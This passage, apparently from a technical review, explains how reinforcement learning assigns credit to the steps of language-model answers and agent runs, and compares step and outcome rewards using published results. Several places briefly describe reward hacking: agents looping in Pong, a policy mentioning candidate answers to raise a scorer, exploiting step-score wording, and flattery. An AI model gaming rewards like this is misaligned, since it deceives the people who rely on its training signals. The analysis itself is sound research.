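The condition about chance matters for assistants that use tools. If a search happens to return an unusually good page, the result improves although no token deserves the credit. DPO's loss has no term for luck, so it would credit the improvement to the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless suggest that DPO on complete runs could teach web-browsing agents to explore well.

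For each pair of answers during training, DPO multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the preferred answer by the same positive number, and that of every token in the rejected answer by the negative of that number. A decisive token therefore gets the same weight as any other token in its answer. If both answers begin with the same words, the updates to those words cancel. Any finer division of credit has to come from patterns across many pairs.

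Rafailov and colleagues looked for such patterns in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards identified both errors and hardly changed for the other tokens. They call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

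In a second test, the model kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of extending a single summary token by token. According to the paper's theory, this amounts to a search for high reward. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to the human-approved ones 10–15% more often than it preferred summaries written without the search. With more than five candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, so the implicit rewards were a useful guide only when the search was limited.

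### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) divides the return of a finished episode among its steps. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict the final return at every step from what has happened so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of a successful repair rises from 0.60 to 0.95 when the assistant fixes the right file, the fix gets a credit of 0.35.

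A correction at the end of each episode makes up for any prediction error, so the new rewards add up to the original return. The best policies therefore stay the same even when the rewards are divided poorly among the steps. With a perfect predictor, the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step, so a learner can estimate an action's worth by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

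A late situation can reveal the outcome by itself. For example, a report that all tests passed predicts success perfectly, so the network could predict the outcome without using the fix that made them pass. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between successive situations, so that it has to store information about the fix when it happens. They also warn that RUDDER can create false rewards, that training the network takes extra time and that it has trouble with very long sequences.

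RUDDER was first tested on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent could either walk to a bomb and try to defuse it, which gave a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode half the time, or run away and collect small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods at every delay, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

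On 52 Atari games, PPO with RUDDER finished with a higher score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower one in 23. If RUDDER had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The researchers report considerable gains on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, four games they selected for their delayed rewards. The method should help on such games, but four games with three training runs each are a small sample.

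Later methods skip the step-by-step prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits step rewards so that they add up to the return, and another that gives every step an equal share of the return. Fitting the sum of step rewards to the return leaves the split among steps as open as fitting the sum to preferences does.

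### RED

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's idea to an existing reward model. They take its score for the answer up to each token, and each token's credit is the change in score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

In an example from RED, the prompt asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the reward model scores the complete answer at 0.8. The standard pipeline assigns the whole 0.8 to the token that ends the answer, while RED divides the reward among the tokens and gives the largest share to the first word, "Yes". The shares add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone, and RED doesn't require further training of the reward model.

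RUDDER trains its network to predict outcomes from unfinished episodes, whereas RED uses a reward model trained only on finished answers. So RED's score for "Yes, Walter Elias" is closer to a grade for that fragment as a complete answer than to a prediction of how the full answer will turn out.

RED's rewards from any token to the end of the response add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the token, so it is another baseline. If the trainer uses the full return from each token onwards, inaccurate scores for partial responses add noise but don't change the average update. With λ below 1, they can also bias the update, unless the critic corrects for them.

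Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on question answering and on summaries, using three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each result against the base model after ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Task and base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
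|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.22 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED raised the reward model's score in every row, though for LLaMA's summaries only from 0.218 to 0.222. GPT-4's margin grew clearly in three rows and barely changed in the others. In another task, which combined scores for helpfulness and harm, RED usually reduced harm. But when used with RLOO, a method without a critic, instead of PPO, RED lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%.

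RED's benefit doesn't require accurate shares of credit for each token. It still beat PPO given only a single final score when the researchers added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the natural variation between them, and kept the total fixed. Accuracy can still matter, because a rival method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than plain PPO on question answering. Li and colleagues don't expect RED to improve mathematics or coding without specialised data, since it scores tokens and cannot accurately reward whole steps of reasoning.

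### Graded scores and their errors

A reward model makes outcome training possible where nobody can write a test. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A reward model's scores are also graded, so eight answers that would all fail a test will usually get eight different scores. GRPO can learn from those differences, whereas it makes no update when all eight answers get the same failing score.

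A reward model's signal is limited by the quality of the human judgements it is trained on. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors they had not seen with 69.6%. A test suite can also be wrong, but it gives the same result on the same code every time.

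The reward model's errors also grow as the policy moves away from the behaviour people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. The drift penalty in the standard pipeline limits the same problem by keeping the assistant close to its starting point. Neither method helps if people prefer the wrong answers, for instance because an assistant has learned to flatter them.

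Dividing the score more finely cannot fix such errors or a faulty test. Inaccurate division adds a separate error, which a rising reward score doesn't reveal. Zhang therefore treats critics, DPO's probability ratios and process reward models (which score each step of a solution) as proxies for a step's contribution until someone checks them against what happens when the assistant continues from that step or takes a different one.

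## Can each step's contribution be estimated from outcomes alone?

Checking a proxy in this way means estimating a step's contribution as Zhang defines it, with a for the action taken, a′ for the stated alternative and z for the situation:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(a) - R(a')\;\big|\;z,\rho\,\big]$$

R(a) is the outcome reward when the assistant takes action a. ρ covers everything that happens afterwards: which model continues, how many steps it may take, how the grader scores the result and which chance events occur. An action's contribution depends on all of these. For example, opening the right file contributes a lot if the model that continues can write the fix, and almost nothing if it can't. Δ is the advantage when the alternative action is sampled afresh from the same policy.

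### Trying both actions

In the crashing-program example, a developer could save a copy of the whole environment after the assistant reads the error report, then start 20 runs from that copy with the wrong edit and 20 with the right one. If 6 of the runs with the wrong edit and 19 of those with the right edit pass the tests, the wrong edit contributes about 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65 relative to the right one, with a standard error of about 0.11.

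Zhang proves that such an average difference is an unbiased estimate of the true Δ, and more runs reduce the noise. The proof requires both branches to start from the same effective state, including any parts that the assistant can't see. They must also have the same continuation policy, length limit, grader and sources of chance, and both actions must be possible in that state.

### Transcripts with a hidden cause

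Without restored states, the data may not even determine whether a step helped or hurt. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The transcript before the action is always the same, the action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose, for instance, that an assistant operates desktop computers by looking at the screen, but the log keeps only text. Half the computers have version 1 of a program, and half have version 2. The assistant sees the version on the screen and always uses command 1 for version 1 and command 2 for version 2. Every attempt succeeds. The log is consistent with two different worlds:

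| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Command 1 works on | Both versions | Version 1 only |
| Command 2 works on | Version 2 only | Both versions |
| Success rate with command 1 everywhere | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate with command 2 everywhere | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution of command 1 relative to command 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Even a million more transcripts would not distinguish world A from world B, because the assistant never uses command 2 on version 1. Trying that combination once would be enough, since it fails in world A and works in world B.

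Logs can replace experiments for estimating an action's effect if nothing missing from them influences both the action and the outcome, and if each action is sometimes taken in the situation being studied. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning meets the first condition if the trainer keeps everything the model received, because the model's choice then depends only on that input and random sampling. The REINFORCE update is therefore correct on average even when the assistant observes little of its environment. The first condition can fail when a method treats situations with different histories as the same.

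### Sampling new continuations

A trainer can restart a language model from any point in its answer by feeding the text up to that point back in. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's critic. The model writes K new continuations from each intermediate point, and the share that reach the correct answer is that point's estimated value. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

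Kazemnejad and colleagues normally sampled K = 9 continuations from each point. Suppose three of nine succeed before a line of reasoning and seven of nine succeed after it. The line's credit is 7/9 − 3/9 ≈ +0.44, with a standard error of about 0.21. If all nine succeed at both points, the credit is 0, whereas episodic credit would make that line more or less likely along with the rest of the answer. The difference matters because most of the reasoning steps they measured had little or no effect on the chance of success.

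The estimates require generating a lot of text. For a solution of ten steps of equal length, nine continuations from each point contain about as much text as 50 complete solutions. The researchers tested VinePPO on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with PPO, GRPO, RLOO, a form of rejection sampling and a variant of DPO. Each method received 64 episodes per question, not counting the continuations, and VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets.

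VinePPO and PPO generated different amounts of text, so training time is a fairer way to compare their efficiency. On the same hardware, VinePPO's iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so this comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment unusually well.

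It also showed that, for most of training, PPO's critic picked the best of five sampled next steps little more often than chance, even though the critic looked well trained by a standard measure of fit. The researchers determined which step was best by using 256 continuations from each.

The method is harder to apply when the assistant uses tools, because feeding the text back in doesn't restore a deleted file or a changed web page. Zhang recommends stating exactly what each branch restores and repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary. The computation required also grows quickly with the length of the run. Nine continuations from every turn of a 70-turn software run would take about as much computation as 320 complete runs.

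### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that uses comparisons already available within a group of attempts. GiGPO collects every occurrence of the same state across the attempts and compares the discounted returns that followed each action.

Their illustration comes from the online shopping tasks in WebShop. Two attempts reach the same page of search results. In the first, the assistant opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If buying takes one more step and the discount factor is 0.95, the actions on the results page compare as follows:

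| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Opens the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the attempt later succeeded. GiGPO adds this local advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

Comparing actions taken from the same state needs no additional attempts and adds less than 0.002% to the training time. However, a state that occurs only once offers no other action to compare, and when every attempt fails, all the returns are 0, so the comparison can't distinguish between actions. Two assistants can also reach the same page with different histories. If only one has already ruled out the first item, they should take different actions.

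### Scoring steps in hindsight

Another approach compares how often an action occurs in successful attempts with how often it occurs overall. In the two-file example, where the success rates are 30% and 20%, the first file is opened in 60% of successful attempts and 50% of all attempts, a ratio of 1.2. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the success rate after opening the first file divided by the overall success rate, or 0.30/0.25.

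*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses the model itself to estimate such ratios. The trainer puts the successful result of an attempt into the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. The exact ratio would divide this probability by the action's probability without hindsight, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt.

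This substitution can reward a step for being predictable. Suppose the assistant always runs the tests at the end of a repair. That step's probability is close to 1 with or without hindsight, so the exact ratio is about 1. But if the average hindsight score in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO's ratio is about 1.7. HCAPO limits the size of the ratios and sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, but neither measure removes this bias. The ratio's accuracy is also limited by how well the model understands which actions led to the result.

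### Dividing credit among steps that depend on each other

The wrong edit and its undo show why removing one step at a time can mislead. Assume that the rest of the repair is in place, and that an undo with nothing to reverse has no effect:

| Steps included | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Wrong edit only | 0 |
| Undo only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

In a successful repair that includes a wrong edit and a later undo of that edit, removing the edit doesn't change the outcome, so the edit's credit is 0. Removing the undo makes the repair fail, so the undo's credit is 1. Training on these numbers would reward the assistant for undoing mistakes without discouraging it from making them.

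A step's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the steps. If the wrong edit comes first, it contributes −1 and the undo contributes +1. If the undo comes first, both contribute 0. The wrong edit therefore gets −0.5 and the undo gets +0.5, which sum to 0, the pair's combined contribution.

SCAR, which Zhang describes, applies this to segments of reasoning. With n segments there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, or more than a million for 20 segments, so SCAR uses only a sample of them. Zhang suggests that its credits could serve as a standard for judging methods that need less computation. That standard would depend on how SCAR scores text with segments missing, and such text can be artificial. For example, removing a wrong edit can leave behind the step that undoes it, which the assistant would not have written if it had never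 made the edit.

### Measuring progress along the way

Some methods avoid the problem by using more information than the final score. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on tasks that end with a list of automatic checks. It runs the checks after every turn and rewards that turn with half the change in the fraction that pass.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others, and there is one check for each change. One attempt reads the list of alarms and stops. Another reads the list, moves the wake-up alarm, turns off one of the others and stops. Both fail, so GRPO can't tell them apart. ProCredit rewards each change in the second attempt with 1/6. It also counts all later rewards towards a turn's return:

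| Turn | Reward | Return from this turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list | 0 | 0.33 |
| Moves the wake-up alarm | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Turns off one other alarm | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Says it has finished | 0 | 0 |

ProCredit subtracts the average return for the task and adds an advantage for the whole attempt. If an assistant reads a list and then makes a change, both steps get the same credit. That makes sense if the assistant needed the list, but a pointless query in the same place would get just as much.

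For search tasks that have known answers but may lack intermediate checks, *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model to compute the average log-probability of the correct answer after each tool call. It rewards each call for the proportional reduction in this value's distance from zero. Halving the distance from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. These one-step rewards add up to the total change, so redundant searches can't increase the sum. A search may return only links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one, so TRACE also credits each turn for progress over the next few turns.

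The frozen model's input also includes what the agent has written. Wang and colleagues, who trained the Wikipedia search agents, warn that a policy can raise this kind of score by mentioning possible answers in its reasoning, without finding new evidence. They give their own scorer only the question and the retrieved documents.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the final check into separate conditions after the attempt has ended. For a flight booking, these might cover the route, the budget and the completed booking. VICT links each condition to the actions that changed or revealed the relevant facts, and gives extra credit only to those actions. Where it finds no reliable link, it keeps the episodic credit. The researchers say that a link makes a step eligible for credit but does not prove that the step caused the outcome. Someone also has to expose the conditions for each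 type of task and verify that together they reproduce the original score.

### Noise from later events

When attempts are compared from the same state, their results still depend on everything that happened afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two WebShop attempts make the same correct choice of flavour on the same product page. One completes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browses more pages and takes 23. GiGPO gives the choice a credit of +3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second.

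A useless action can also get credit by luck. In a task to cool a pot and put it on a stove, the assistant washes the pot in four attempts, although washing doesn't cool it. One of these attempts succeeds because of later actions. GiGPO gives the washing a credit of +4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in the other three.

AdaStep multiplies the local credit in each state by a weight before adding it to the episode's credit. With many attempts, the best weight is the share of the variance in returns that comes from the choice of action:

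$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[R]}$$

In the two-file example, the success rates of 0.30 and 0.20 have a variance of 0.0025. The pass-or-fail results have a variance of 0.1875, so the weight is only 1.3%. If the assistant instead chose equally often between edits with success rates of 0.95 and 0.30, the weight would be 45%. AdaStep estimates the weight from the existing attempts and changes the two credits for the correct flavour to +1.07 and +0.35.

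*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance differently. Its method, GACA, gives more weight to local credit when the model's response was improbable compared with its other responses in the same attempt, since this suggests that the model had real alternatives. The researchers compared several mixtures on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

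| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Half of each | 93.05% |
| GACA's adaptive mixture | 96.88% |
| GACA's weights shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.54% |

Combining the two kinds of credit clearly helped, because the equal mixture beat either one alone by at least 7 points. The evidence for adaptive weights is weaker, because their 3.83-point lead over the equal mixture amounts to about five of the 128 evaluation tasks. GACA's result also comes from a single training run, at the checkpoint that scored best on those tasks.

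### Gains over episodic credit

The table compares success rates with GRPO's, in percent:

| Method | Tasks | Model parameters | GRPO | Finer credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 1.5B / 7B | 72.8 / 77.6 | 86.7 / 90.8 |
| GiGPO | WebShop | 1.5B / 7B | 56.8 / 66.1 | 67.4 / 75.2 |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7B | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| VICT | ALFWorld | 1.5B | 72.8 | 91.0 |
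| VICT | WebShop | 1.5B | 56.8 | 81.7 |
| ProCredit | AppWorld | 4B / 9B / 35B | 66.3 / 72.8 / 75.0 | 71.5 / 78.2 / 78.7 |

Feng and colleagues gave GiGPO and GRPO the same number of attempts and the same amount of memory. HCAPO needs extra model passes to score the steps. VICT and ProCredit need no extra model runs, but they use checks that GRPO combines into a single score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, TRACE raised accuracy from 7.2% to 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.4% to 42.6% with a 30-billion-parameter model. Those gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include any improvement that ordinary outcome training would have produced.

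In the ALFWorld and WebShop rows, the GRPO scores for all three methods agree to the decimal, so they probably come from the same training runs, and the rows are not fully independent. That baseline may also be weak. GACA's episode-only test reached 85.94% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.8% for GRPO in the table. GiGPO rose from 86.7% to 93.29% in a later setup with newer training software. Changes in the setup can therefore matter about as much as the method of assigning credit.

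The two environments also suit these methods because their pages and rooms recur often enough for GiGPO to find matching states. ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement, since GACA reached 98.18% there with a 7-billion-parameter model.

ProCredit's test is more demanding. AppWorld tasks require changes across several simulated apps, and the researchers trained every reinforcement learning method three times at each model size. ProCredit beat the best outcome-only method, which was not always GRPO, by 4.1 points with the smallest model, 1.2 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. On a harder set of tasks, including some with unfamiliar apps, the leads were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points.

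Ma and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from knowing how much progress an attempt made or when that progress occurred. Adding the final progress to GRPO's score for the whole attempt changed the success rate by −0.9, +2.0 and +1.4 points at the three model sizes, within the variation between training runs. Spreading progress over tokens didn't help either, but crediting it to the turn where it occurred did.

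GiGPO received the same progress rewards in this test but scored 64.5%, 69.8% and 57.0%, below GRPO at every size. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its discount factor of 0.95, which favours short attempts and leads to failures on hard tasks. At that discount, a reward 40 turns away counts for only 13% of its value.

### When finer credit is worth its cost

Sampling more runs from one step may be no more informative than making ordinary attempts. If the success rate is 0.30 with one file and 0.20 with the other, a trainer who can restore the situation needs about 37 runs with each file, or 74 in total, before the difference equals its standard error. Ordinary outcome training reaches the same signal-to-noise ratio after about 75 attempts, which also provide information about every other step.

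Restoring a situation from a saved copy saves more when the situation occurs late or rarely. If only one attempt in twenty reaches the choice between the files, ordinary training needs about 1,500 attempts to encounter it 75 times. From a saved copy, 74 continuations are enough, and each covers only the rest of the task. For long software runs, branching from a few important turns is therefore more practical than branching from all 70. In mathematics, the model can return to any line without restoring an environment, and training with VinePPO took less time overall even though it sampled from every step.

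These methods don't help if the continuations almost always fail. At a success rate of 1%, all nine continuations from a given point fail 91% of the time, so most steps get an estimated credit of 0. GiGPO's comparisons and dividing the reward with Shapley values don't create a signal when every result is 0. Checks that detect partial progress can still provide one, and if they already exist, running them after each turn requires no additional attempts.

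## Are step rewards better than outcome rewards, and which are easier to cheat?

Few tasks come with checks that a trainer can run after every step. A line in a proof, or a decision to open one file before another, usually has no test of its own. A process reward model learns to score each step of a solution, and training can use those scores as rewards. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. The step scores depend on the labels used to train the process reward model, which come either from people or from sampled continuations.

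### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step per line, and had contractors label the steps. Contractors marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong. They stopped at the first negative step. This limited the labelling work, because finding the first mistake takes the same work as deciding whether a solution without a checkable answer is correct.

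The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions are wrong because the researchers ranked the model's solutions with their latest process reward model and sent contractors the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. They chose these because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, random sampling needed about 2.6 times as many labels for the same benefit.

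The reward model learned to predict the label after each step. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that its steps were correct. Four steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.21, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

In an early phase, contractors had instead built solutions one step at a time, either approving one of several proposed steps or writing their own. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. A judge that checks only whether each step is correct would find nothing wrong with them.

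### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically because human labels are expensive. A second model, the "completer", writes N continuations from each step of a solution, and software compares their final answers with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

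Math-Shepherd used such continuations once, to train a reward model that could then score new steps without sampling. VinePPO later used them directly to calculate credit during training.

The researchers checked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More continuations made them less accurate, because a step gets a label of 1 if any continuation succeeds. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the mistake has a 34% chance of getting a label of 1 with four continuations and a 97% chance with 32.

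A contractor's label records whether the reasoning is right so far, whereas a continuation label records whether a particular completer can still reach the answer. In the crashing program example, a contractor would mark the wrong edit as negative. If 30% of continuations recover from that edit, its soft label would be about 0.3. With eight continuations, there would be a 94% chance that at least one recovers, which would make the hard label 1. Conversely, a correct step gets a label of 0 if the completer never reaches the answer from it.

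It is unclear whether automatic or human labels are better. *Math-Shepherd* found that its automatic labels selected solutions to MATH problems better than the human labels in PRM800K did, but the automatic dataset was four times as large and came from models more like the ones being judged. Yang and colleagues cite later work that found labels from continuations often inferior to human ones and proposed a filter that combines the two.

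### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome rewards, using school mathematics problems and a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step. For the second measure, human raters judged the steps of 200 such solutions from each main version of the model.

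All the reinforcement learning was expert iteration, in which the model imitates its own selected solutions. When answering test questions, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one:

| Training | How it picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitates its own solutions that had right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
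| Imitates human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitates its own solutions that had right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitates its own solutions that the outcome reward model preferred | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then the outcome reward model's choices | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then the process reward model's choices | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

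The first two rows have similar final answers but very different reasoning. For example, on a question about face masks over two days, the model that learned only from final answers stated that there are two days in a day but still reached the correct answer, 12.

The figures for reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters agreed on it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The first two rows also compare outcomes with human solutions, not with step rewards. The last two rows compare scores for whole solutions with scores for steps, and the results are practically the same.

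One reason may be that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a wrong step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only in domains like mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a good result.

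Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It also generalized to 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it chose among 100 solutions:

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
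| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model instead of contractors to label identical sets of solutions, either step by step or as a whole. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, because a model trained on outcomes has to infer where a failed solution went wrong, and most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere.

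However, Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model that only chooses among finished solutions encounters only mistakes that turn up by chance. Training on its scores pushes the model that writes the solutions towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a reward model that selects solutions well may still work poorly as a training reward.

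*Math-Shepherd* trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using either a reward at the end of each step or one learned score at the end of the solution. Accuracy on school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with the single score. On competition problems, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the single score.

Both rewards were learned, so the experiment did not compare step rewards with a check of the answer. Before PPO, the process reward model picked a correct solution to 37.3% of the competition problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, it fell behind the vote, with 41.1% compared with 42.3%. The researchers think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the solution-generating model after PPO had improved it.

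### Step rewards against answer checks

A direct comparison with answer checks came in 2025. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to fine-tune three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. One version of each model learned only from step scores, one only from answer checks, and one from step scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The method, PURE, counts the lowest step score in a solution instead of adding the scores up. The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

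| Base model | Before training | Answer checks | Step scores | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks, and training with them took roughly 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Combining the two did best. Its largest lead over answer checks, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark of 40 problems. The 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-7B is spread over four benchmarks. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened when training went on too long.

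According to findings cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models typically fail to generalize to mathematics harder than the two standard benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticize a solution step by step. For agents, even the step labels are uncertain. Of the 42 credit assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 address the difficulty of checking individual steps, the most common of the six difficulties in that survey.

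Two papers from 2026 propose ways around this. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a judge to reason about a solution and then predict whether its outcome is correct, and rewards the judge only for the prediction. A judge that examines the steps accurately should predict better, so training on outcomes can also improve its judgement of steps. This works only if the steps determine the outcome and the judge cannot predict the outcome without reasoning about them. The method deliberately uses an effect that Uesato and colleagues had noticed in their outcome reward model.

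*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no learned judges. Each component of a program declares its input and output types, and software checks every step against them, so nobody has to label anything. But a value of the right type can still be wrong, so these checks cover only part of what makes a step correct.

### The case for one checked outcome

DeepSeek considered process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels do not scale. DeepSeek also argued that a learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process. It accepted that such models rank finished answers well, but found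 this benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Step rewards from a learned model are arguably easier to cheat than outcome rewards based on a known answer, because the model's scores depend partly on wording. A solution of 20 steps gives the policy 20 places to find wording that the model overrates. Comparing the final answer with a known one checks less of the solution, but no change in wording can make a wrong number match. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in them without reasoning any better.

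Cheng and colleagues showed how much the damage depends on the rule that combines the scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step to the end. PURE uses the lowest score instead. With r for the step scores, n for the number of steps, w for the worst step and no discounting, the returns are:

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

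Take a solution of four steps, with invented scores, in which the third step contains an error:

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Calculates correctly | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the error | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

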